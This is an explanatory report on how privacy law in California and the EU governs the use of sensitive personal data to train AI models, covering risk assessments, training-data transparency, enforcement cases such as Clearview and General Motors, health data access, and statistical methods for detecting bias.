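A business must give people a notice when or before it collects their information. The notice lists the categories of data, including sensitive ones, the purposes, the storage periods and whether the business sells or shares the data. If the business later wants to use the data for an incompatible purpose, it must issue a new notice and obtain consent. A company therefore can't use old health records for an unexpected kind of training just by rewriting its privacy policy.

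People can also opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. A sale includes any transfer to a third party for money or other valuable consideration, and sharing means passing data on for advertising based on people's activity across websites and apps. A therapy app that licenses transcripts to an AI company for a fee is selling them. If the business knows that a user is under 16, it needs the user's permission before it sells or shares their data, or a parent's permission if the user is under 13.

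Hiring an outside firm to train a model is not a sale if the contract restricts what the firm may do with the data. The contract must name the specific purpose, not just refer to the agreement as a whole. Even so, the regulations let the firm use a client's data to improve the services it provides to that client, as long as it does not use the data to perform services for anyone else. In the agency's example, an email marketing firm can learn from how one client's customers respond and offer the improved service to everyone, but it can't use that client's address list for another client. By analogy, a transcription company could probably use a clinic's recordings to improve its speech recogniser, but it would struggle to defend a recogniser that sometimes reproduced the names of the clinic's patients in other clients' transcripts.

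The right to delete has exceptions, including one for internal uses that fit the person's expectations. A developer might use this exception to keep training data, but the argument is weak if the person asked for deletion because they objected to the training.

Data brokers may have fewer records to sell to developers because Californians can use a state website to send one deletion request to more than 575 registered brokers. The California Privacy Protection Agency can fine a broker $200 for each day that its entry in the state's register contains an error.

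### Risk assessments since January 2026

The agency's current regulations require a business to assess the risks before it begins processing any sensitive personal information, except for some routine uses of employees' data, such as paying wages. The GDPR, by contrast, requires an impact assessment for special categories mainly when they are processed on a large scale.

Some training requires an assessment even if the data are not sensitive. This applies when a business processes personal information that it intends to use to train:

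- automated technology for significant decisions, meaning those that provide or deny someone credit, housing, education, work or health care
- face recognition, emotion recognition or other technology that verifies people's identity
- technology that identifies or profiles people from automated measurements of their bodies, such as their voice or gestures

Automated decision-making technology here means technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool that advises a recruiter falls outside the definition if the recruiter understands its output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

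"Intends to use" includes permitting others to use the technology in this way, or planning to permit it. For example, a developer that trains a language model on its customers' conversations and lets employers use the model to reject job applicants automatically may need an assessment for the training, even though it does not reject applicants itself. If the developer supplies the system to another business for such decisions, it must also give that business the facts it needs for its own assessment.

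The assessment has to weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, the business and the public. The business must record:

- its specific purpose, which can't be something as general as "to improve our services"
- the categories of data and the minimum it needs
- how it will collect and use the data, where they come from and how long it will keep them
- roughly how many people the data concern, what it has told them and who else will receive the data
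- the safeguards it plans
- whether it will go ahead, and who contributed to and approved the assessment

It must also identify the benefits and the possible harms. The agency's examples of harm include discrimination, higher prices, stigma, physical violence and distress at the disclosure of a purchase of pregnancy tests. Its examples of safeguards include differential privacy and federated learning, in which the training data stay on separate devices or servers.

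| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New processing | Complete the assessment before starting |
| Processing that began before 2026 and continues | 31 December 2027 |
| A material change, such as a new purpose | Update as soon as feasible, within 45 days at most |
| No material change | Review at least every three years |
| Filing for assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| Filing for later assessments | 1 April of the following year |
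| The agency or the Attorney General asks for the full report | 30 days |

The routine filing contains only basic facts, such as the number of assessments and the categories of data involved. A senior executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The goal stated in the regulations is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself weighs them. Unlike a European controller, which must consult its data protection authority when a high risk remains, the business does not have to consult the agency. How much the assessments restrain businesses will therefore depend on how often the state asks to see them.

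### AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that the topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

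The law does not require developers to disclose separately whether a dataset contains sensitive data. It also uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes people's own public posts. A developer could therefore collect thousands of posts like the cyclist's and accurately state that they contain no personal information. Even a developer that reports personal information in its dataset does not have to identify anyone, so a reader can't learn from the summary whether a particular diagnosis is included.

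Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's Attorney General over California's training data law in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, xAI relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

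On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The company appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supported the state in a brief arguing that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP expected the appeal court to rule before the end of the year and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

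xAI's trade secret argument would be stronger if the law required developers to publish the datasets or a detailed inventory. A summary can be short and general, which makes it easier to defend in court but also less useful to anyone worried about their own data.

### Healthline, General Motors and other cases

In July 2025 Healthline, which publishes health articles online, agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by the Attorney General, Rob Bonta. Readers had tried to opt out of targeted advertising, but the opt-out did not work properly, and Healthline kept sending advertisers information that included article titles. Some titles suggested that the reader had already received a particular diagnosis.

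In its complaint, the state called these data "highly intimate" but avoided the question of whether they were sensitive personal information, according to *Failure to Honor Consumer Opt-Out Requests* (Marmor and Shively, 2025). The question is difficult because people also read about the illnesses of parents or friends, and the statute covers only information that a business collects and analyses as health information. The state relied instead on the opt-out failures and on the rule that a business may use data only for expected or compatible purposes. Under the settlement, which became final on 28 July (Goodwin, 2025), Healthline must not share article titles that suggest a diagnosis with third parties. It must also audit its contracts and report to the state every year, according to PPC Land.

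The case closest to machine learning involves General Motors. From 2020 to 2024, the company sold the location and driving records of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The brokers wanted to develop a product that rated drivers for insurers. General Motors had collected the records through OnStar, a navigation and emergency service, and its privacy policy stated that it did not sell them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the state's complaint also alleged that people could not limit the disclosure of their precise location.

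In May 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million, subject to court approval. This was the largest CCPA penalty until then, though the company had made about $20 million from selling driving data nationwide. It must delete the driving data it still holds within 180 days, unless customers expressly agree otherwise or the data serve certain internal uses. It must also ask the brokers to delete theirs. The terms the state announced do not mention models or scores that the brokers built with the data.

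This was also the Attorney General's first case on data minimisation. The state objected that the company had kept the records long after it needed them for OnStar and then sold them. That objection matters to any developer that stores customer data in case they are useful for training.

The privacy agency's largest recent fines have mostly concerned opt-outs from advertising. Examples include the Hertz fine of November 2026 and the $2.975 million that FedEx agreed to pay in the same month, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. A smaller case involved much more sensitive data. Rickenbacher Data, which trades as Datamasters, sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction. In an order of 30 December 2025, the agency fined the company $45,000 for failing to register under the Delete Act, the state's law on data brokers. The agency's *Board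 decisions* lists the order only under that law, not under the CCPA. Selling such a list is not in itself illegal in California if the seller registers and follows the rules on notice, opt-outs and limits.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could override these rules by passing a law, and some of its members have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California has continued to enforce the CCPA, most recently against Hertz. xAI is challenging AB 2013 on constitutional grounds and doesn't claim that a federal law overrides it.

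### A fitness app

Suppose a Californian company runs a fitness app with 400,000 users in the state and annual revenue of $50 million. Users' watches record their heart rate and their phones record their routes. The company wants to use these records to train a model that recommends workouts.

The routes are sensitive because they are precise geolocation. The heart-rate records are probably sensitive too, because the company collects and analyses them to assess people's fitness. If the company knows that a user is under 16, everything it holds about that user is sensitive.

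The company should then consider what its users expect. If it has always advertised the app as a personal coach, users probably expect the app to learn from their workouts, and training the model improves a service they already use. The company could then argue that it may train even on the records of people who have asked it to limit the use of their data. It can't rely on the exemption for processing that does not infer characteristics, since the model has to estimate how fit each user is. Leaving those people's records out would be safer. It would avoid a dispute over an unsettled rule and would probably remove little data. If the app has so far offered only a map and a stopwatch, the company has a weaker case and should consider asking everyone for consent.

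The model probably needs distance, gradient and pace, but not coordinates. If the company calculates these figures first and trains only on them, the training data will not show where users live or which clinic they visit. The company should also state in its notice at collection that it uses heart-rate and route records to train a model that recommends workouts, and say how long it keeps them.

The company must complete a risk assessment before training starts because it is processing sensitive personal information. Profiling people from measurements of their bodies is probably a second reason, and one assessment can cover both. The company should consider, for example, whether a sudden change in someone's recommendations could reveal a pregnancy or a heart condition to a partner who sees the screen. If the company completes the assessment in December 2026, it must file the basic facts by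 1 April 2028.

Later changes to the product could bring further duties. If the model recommends gentler exercise because a user has visited a hospital, it is inferring something about the user's health from their presence at a sensitive location, and that inference separately requires an assessment. If the company trains and adds a chatbot that writes exercise plans, AB 2013 will probably require it to publish a summary of the data used to train the chatbot.

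A life insurer might offer to buy the records to train a model that predicts early death. This would be a sale, so users could opt out, and the company would have to let them do so inside the app. Lyft agreed in October 2026 to pay $1.8 million over claims that its app had no such option, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Users could also invoke the right to limit, because the app does not need the insurer's model to help them plan a run. But an opt-out would not be enough, because people who record their runs do not expect a life insurer to study them. The company would need each user's consent before it handed over any of their records.

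## Datasets of faces, voices and medical records

Developers can delete a stray diagnosis from a web crawl, but they can't remove the faces from a face recognition dataset or the illnesses from a collection of hospital scans. The GDPR and the CCPA both apply stricter rules to faces and voices when a company sets out to identify people. The EU has created a permit system that will open hospital data to developers from March 2029. California leaves hospital records to medical privacy law, which largely stops applying once a hospital has de-identified them.

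### How a face or voice becomes a template

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture and adjusts it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512, called a template. Developers train this network on labelled photographs of thousands of people until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the software measures the distance between their templates and reports a match if it is below a set threshold.

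Voice recognition works in much the same way. The software cuts a recording into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A network condenses these measurements into a voiceprint, a template that depends on who is speaking and as little as possible on what they say.

Under the GDPR, a photograph or recording normally yields biometric data when software computes a template that can identify someone. A company that trains a transcription tool on a podcast archive is therefore using ordinary personal data, unless the speakers discuss something sensitive. If the company computes voiceprints to find which guests appear in several episodes, it is processing biometric data and needs an Article 9 exception.

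Face images and voice recordings can count as biometric earlier under Californian law than under the GDPR. The Californian definition of biometric information includes images and recordings from which someone could extract a template, if the business uses them or intends to use them to establish identity. Portraits collected for a face search engine may therefore be biometric information before any software has analysed them. They become sensitive personal information when the business processes them to identify people uniquely.

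Neither law makes clear whether training a face recogniser counts as identifying the people in the training pictures. The training consists of telling thousands of people apart by their faces, which is very close to unique identification. A developer could argue that it isn't identifying anyone, because it already knows who the people are and computes their templates only to improve the network. But a developer in the EU would be wise to assume that Article 9 applies and obtain explicit consent. It has a better argument if it trains a model to detect whether drivers are falling asleep, because that model doesn't need to tell drivers apart.

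The Digital Omnibus would relax the GDPR's ban for one use of biometric templates, verifying that people are who they claim to be. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft distinguishes verification, which compares a person's data with a single template, from identification, which searches a database for a match. Companies could verify people's identity, subject to safeguards, if those people kept sole control of their biometric data, for instance by storing the template on their own phone. This would do little to help anyone assembling a training set, because the company normally could not read the templates.

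### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to police forces. According to a decision by the French authority CNIL, *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022* (2022), Clearview collects images from social media and anywhere else a search engine can reach. By October 2022 it had more than 20 billion images. It computes a template from each photograph and stores the templates in a searchable database. When a customer uploads a picture of a face, the software computes its template and looks for similar ones.

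The Dutch data protection authority's May 2024 decision against Clearview, summarised by the EDPB, sets out the legal grounds most fully. The authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands and had violated Article 9 by processing their biometric data. Clearview had also failed to inform people adequately, answer two requests for access, or appoint a representative in the EU.

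It did not help Clearview that the photographs were public. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves would fit poorly in any case, because friends, employers and newspapers post many pictures of other people. Someone who posts her own holiday photograph has also not published a biometric template that lets strangers find other pictures of her.

A company with an EU headquarters normally deals with one lead authority. Clearview has no office in the EU, so each national authority can fine it, but only on behalf of people in the authority's own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains.

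| Country | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million fine and an order to delete Italians' data |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Fine of just over £7.5 million and an enforcement notice |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million fine |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine and an order to delete data, followed by a €5.2 million penalty in April 2023 |
| Austria | 2023 | No fine, but an order to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |
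| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million fine and four orders backed by further penalties |

The French penalty of 2023 came after Clearview sent no proof that it had complied with the first decision, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) describes the Greek fine as a record and reports that privacy campaigners celebrated it as historic. The Austrian decision was much weaker. A lawyer at noyb complained that Clearview's processing seemed to be illegal only in the case of people who filed a complaint, according to the IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*.

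Clearview has not paid any of the fines and contested only the British one in court, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. It can't appeal the Dutch fine because it did not object in time, but its chief legal officer said the decision is "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable" in a statement reported by Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). In April 2025 the Italian authority was still asking American officials for help formally notifying the company of its fine, and Italians' data remained on Clearview's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

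In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria under section 63 of the country's Data Protection Act, which makes some GDPR violations a crime, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Clearview's executives could be personally liable and even go to prison, noyb said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A criminal case may not worry executives who never need to visit Europe much, but it would make traveling there riskier.

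The British case is about whether UK data protection law applies to Clearview as a foreign company. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no power to fine Clearview, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the UK version of the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. It also argues that UK law does not cover services to foreign police and security agencies. The campaign group Privacy International replies that only states can claim this exemption, not their private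 suppliers. If the court accepts Clearview's last argument, a foreign company could build a face database of British people without complying with UK data protection law, as long as its customers were foreign governments.

Europeans are still in the database despite the fines, but the decisions have probably kept Clearview out of much of the European market. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they are not allowed to use Clearview's services, and it can fine them far more easily than it can fine Clearview.

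### Everalbum and the deletion of models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has more power over American companies. It doesn't enforce the CCPA, but it can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the country. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised not to use face recognition unless users switched it on. But for users outside three American states and the EU, the app switched it on automatically and gave them no way to turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

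The order required Everalbum to delete those photographs and all the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures and videos. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* reports that the order also covered the templates, and quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra's remark that the company must "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Chopra noted that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data. A company that deletes the photographs but keeps the model loses very little, because it usually wanted the photographs to build the model.

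Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. In 2022 the FTC required the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to delete every algorithm derived from children's data it had collected improperly.

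In 2023 the FTC applied the remedy to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same.

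The FTC did not go as far with Amazon, which had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. Even then, Amazon failed to delete all the transcripts. It used the unlawfully kept data to improve its software. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training because children's speech differs from adults'. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million and had to delete certain recordings and stop training on them, but the announced terms did not require it to delete models it had already trained.

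The FTC now appears less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with OkCupid, a dating service. The FTC alleged that in 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photographs, with location and other data, to a company in which its founders had invested, and had placed no restrictions on their use. The settlement prohibits OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but requires no payment or deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the same day Commissioner Mark Meador described the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

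Clarifai, which makes face recognition software, received the photographs. It deleted them anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). By then it had held the photographs for more than eleven years. It did not say how long it had used the models, and customers may well have benefited from them for years. Deleting the originals also does not remove any copies or later models derived from them.

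These cases were also mainly about broken promises and careless use, not the sensitivity of the data. If Everalbum had told its users plainly that it would train face recognition on their pictures, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. European authorities don't need to find deception. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, they can order a developer to delete a model it trained without a legal basis, if deletion is proportionate.

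### The AI Act's bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through the "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping is untargeted if the software collects whatever faces it finds, as Clearview's does, rather than images of particular people. The ban applies even if some of the pictures were collected with consent and the purpose is useful. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

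The ban covers only facial recognition databases, so it doesn't stop a company from scraping voices. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission took the view that a developer may scrape faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, since such a model doesn't recognise anyone. That developer must still comply with the GDPR. The ban is also limited to creating or expanding a database, so European authorities will still need the GDPR to challenge searches of the pictures Clearview already has.

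Article 5 of the AI Act also bans biometric categorisation systems that sort people to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. An app that guesses from a portrait whether a man is gay is therefore illegal in the EU, even if it does not collect his name and its guesses are usually wrong. The Act can cover such an app because its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require the data to allow unique identification.

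That list does not include health, so a company may sell software that checks people's voices for early signs of Parkinson's disease, though it needs an Article 9 exception under the GDPR because the results are health data. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. For example, a team with properly licensed portraits can label them by skin colour to see whether some groups are missing. A separate ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

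### The European Health Data Space

The EU has chosen to make supervised access to medical records easier through the European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327), which entered into force in March 2025. One part of the regulation covers patients' access to their own records. The part that matters to developers covers "secondary use", meaning any use of health data for purposes other than caring for the patient the data describe.

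Each member state must set up a health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use the data. Hospitals, disease registries, makers of wellness apps and other holders of health data have to supply what the body asks for, with exemptions mainly for very small businesses and individual researchers. A company that wants to train a model would go through these steps:

1. It applies for a data permit, explaining its purpose, the data it needs and the safeguards it will use.
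2. The access body decides within three months, which it can extend by three more.
3. The holder supplies the data to the access body, normally within another three months.
4. The company receives anonymised data if these are enough for its purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data. The access body or another trusted body keeps the key that links the codes to patients.
5. The company works on the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that records who does what.

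The purposes permitted by Article 53 include scientific research related to health or care, which expressly covers "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices and AI systems. The work must aim to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results, but a company may sell the resulting product. This is much more specific than the GDPR's own research exception, under which developers must find a suitable national law. The regulation is the kind of EU law that the exception requires, but a developer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as legitimate interest.

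Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people described, to set their insurance premiums, to refuse them jobs or credit, or to advertise. Users also may not try to re-identify anyone. Users who break these rules or take personal data out of the secure environment can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and the access body can exclude them from the system for up to five years.

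Patients' consent isn't required, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that decision later. Opting out doesn't affect permits the access body has already issued. Member states may also pass laws that let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out for certain important public purposes. One argument for an opt-out is that people who agree to take part in research tend to differ from those who don't reply, so a model trained only on the first group may work badly for the second. The objection is that many patients will never hear about the system, so not opting out is poor evidence that they are happy for a company to train a model on their psychiatric notes.

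Users may download only non-personal data from the secure environment, which creates a difficulty peculiar to machine learning. A table of averages is easy to check for personal data, but a trained model may have memorised individual records, as the clinical experiments of 2025 and 2026 showed. If the model isn't anonymous by the standard of Opinion 28/2024, the company presumably can't take it out, and so can't sell it. Access bodies will therefore have to judge whether models are anonymous, which Europe's data protection authorities have themselves found hard.

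Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. They cover genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories from March 2031. Until the rules apply, developers have to rely on the GDPR, national law and agreements with individual hospitals. The regulation does not prevent such agreements after 2029.

### Medical records in California

The CCPA exempts most hospital records. It doesn't apply to medical information governed by California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), or to patient information governed by the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. The CCPA also exempts data from clinical trials and other studies conducted under recognised rules for research on people. A patient therefore can't use the CCPA's right to limit the use of sensitive data against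 a hospital that wants to train a model on her scans.

The CCPA exempts medical information governed by the CMIA or HIPAA. It therefore covers a person's heart rate stored in an ordinary fitness app, but not the same person's heart rate measured by a cardiologist in a clinic. The CMIA also treats some apps as health care providers, including many that offer mental health or reproductive health services.

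These medical laws are stricter than the CCPA in that a hospital generally needs the patient's written authorisation before it discloses identifiable records for a purpose unrelated to care, payment or running the hospital. Both laws have research exceptions. HIPAA allows research without authorisation if a review board approves a waiver, or if the hospital removes the most direct identifiers and the recipient signs an agreement on how it will use the data. The CMIA's research exception names recipients such as public agencies, clinical investigators and non-profit institutions, so a commercial developer may have trouble using it.

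De-identification removes most of these limits. Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. It can delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs, voiceprints, record numbers and all dates more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The hospital may then sell or license the data for training without asking the patients.

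California added protections for de-identified patient data in 2020. Nobody may re-identify the data or try to, except for purposes such as treatment, certain research and testing whether the de-identification works. A contract to sell or license the data must state that they include de-identified patient information, prohibit re-identification and bar the buyer or licensee from passing them on without the same restrictions. A business covered by the CCPA that sells or discloses such data must say so in its privacy policy and identify the method it used to de-identify them. The exemption no longer applies to data that have been re-identified.

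### The same chest X-rays under both regimes

A hospital that shares chest X-rays with a company to train a lung cancer detection model can remove the patient's name, date of birth and scan time from each file's header, along with any name or number printed on the image, but it has to leave the ribs and lungs. In 2022, Kai Packhäuser and colleagues in Germany showed that a neural network could tell with about 96% accuracy whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, sometimes when the scans were more than ten years apart. Somebody with one named X-ray of a patient might therefore find others in a supposedly anonymous collection. Models can also infer a patient's race from the images.

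A Californian hospital would probably delete the 18 identifiers, sign a licence with the required terms and send the files to the company. The company could train a model on its own servers and sell it. X-rays are not usually treated as comparable to full-face photographs, and most recipients have no named X-rays to compare them with. The hospital would face more legal risk if it knew that the company also held named scans of the same patients from another source.

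In the EU in December 2026, the same files are probably still personal data, at least while the hospital keeps a key linking them to patients or the company could realistically identify the patients. The hospital and the company then both need an Article 9 exception. They could ask patients for explicit consent, which is impractical for scans that go back fifteen years, or set up a genuine research project under national law.

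From March 2029 the company could apply to the access body instead. The hospital could not simply refuse, even if it preferred to license the scans exclusively to a competitor. The access body would remove the scans of patients who had opted out, and the company would train its model inside the secure environment. The company would have to show that the model contained no personal data before taking it out.

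| | EU, December 2026 | EU, permit from March 2029 | California, de-identified scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The hospital and the company, under the GDPR and national law | The health data access body | The hospital |
| Patients' choice | Consent, or whatever the national research law provides | Opt-out, without reasons | None required |
| Where training happens | Wherever the parties agree, with suitable security | In a secure processing environment | On the company's own servers, if the licence allows |
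| Re-identification | Usually unlawful without a legal basis and an exception | Expressly forbidden, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Forbidden, with listed exceptions |
| Main obstacle | Finding an exception that covers a commercial product | Time, and proving that the model is anonymous | Removing the identifiers properly |

California is much quicker for the company, since the time limits for a European permit could add up to a year before training starts. For patients, the greatest difference is in what can be done if something goes wrong. A European access body can revoke the permit and end the company's access to the data, which never left the access body's control. A Californian hospital that discovers a breach of its licence can sue and demand the files back, but it has to rely on the company to say how many copies exist.

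## Using sensitive data to detect and correct bias

To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer needs to know which people in the test data belong to that group. Privacy law makes this information hard to obtain. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Act has let companies that develop or use AI process special category data to detect and correct bias if they meet six conditions. California has no equivalent rule, but it has less need for one because the CCPA does not prohibit processing sensitive data by default.

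### Why deleting the attribute does not help

Deleting the ethnicity column to stop a model from discriminating by ethnicity is an example of "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because a model can often predict the missing column from the others.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example based on a real Dutch case. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses an algorithm to look for students who falsely claim to have moved out. The algorithm considers students' type of education, their age and how far they live from their parents. It does not consider ethnicity, but if students from one ethnic group more often live close to their parents, the algorithm may flag them more often.

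The agency can check for proxies by calculating whether each factor correlates with ethnicity and whether the three together predict it, since factors that are only weakly correlated with ethnicity may predict it well in combination. If the agency has deleted the ethnicity column, the proxies remain in the data, but the agency can no longer measure their effect.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

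The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the health of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

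The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking only its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers could discover it because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. They examined one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

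In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* addressed the same problem with AEquity, a tool that helps developers choose what a model should predict. The researchers compared chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as possible targets, using a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. They report that this sample, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target. They still needed to know patients' race, but for about a thousand people instead of tens of thousands.

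### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. Write Ŷ = 1 if the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant is creditworthy, and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity means that the model approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity means that it approves the same share of the creditworthy people in each group:

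P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The table shows invented results for 1,400 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, approved | 720 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 780 (78%) |
| Other applicants | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, approved | 30 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| All applicants approved | 750 of 1,200 (62.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 820 of 1,400 (59%) |

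A bank that does not know its applicants' ethnicity can see only the last column, where 78% of creditworthy applicants get a loan. Group B is so small that its lower approval rate reduces this figure by only two percentage points. Comparing the groups shows that the model violates both equal opportunity, with a gap of 20 percentage points, and demographic parity, with a gap of 27.5.

Now suppose the bank corrects the model so that it approves 80 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in group B. The model then satisfies equal opportunity, but it approves only 45% of group B overall, against 62.5% of group A, because fewer applicants in group B are creditworthy. To achieve demographic parity as well, the bank would have to lend to more people who are likely to default, or reject more creditworthy people in group A.

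Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity for this reason. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy it, but might fail demographic parity. They also point out that a bank could achieve demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group.

Equal opportunity takes the outcome Y as given, so it does not account for any discrimination by employers that has made people in group B less creditworthy. The bank also learns about repayment only from people it lends to, so it has to estimate how many rejected applicants were creditworthy. In the health case, a test that used cost as the outcome would have repeated the algorithm's mistake.

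### How many people a test needs

Suppose the bank had tested only 50 creditworthy people from group B and approved 30 of them. The approval rate would still be 60%, but the estimate would be much less certain. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 46% to 74%, so the gap with group A could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 points. To measure group B's rate to within 5 points, the bank would need to test about 370 such people.

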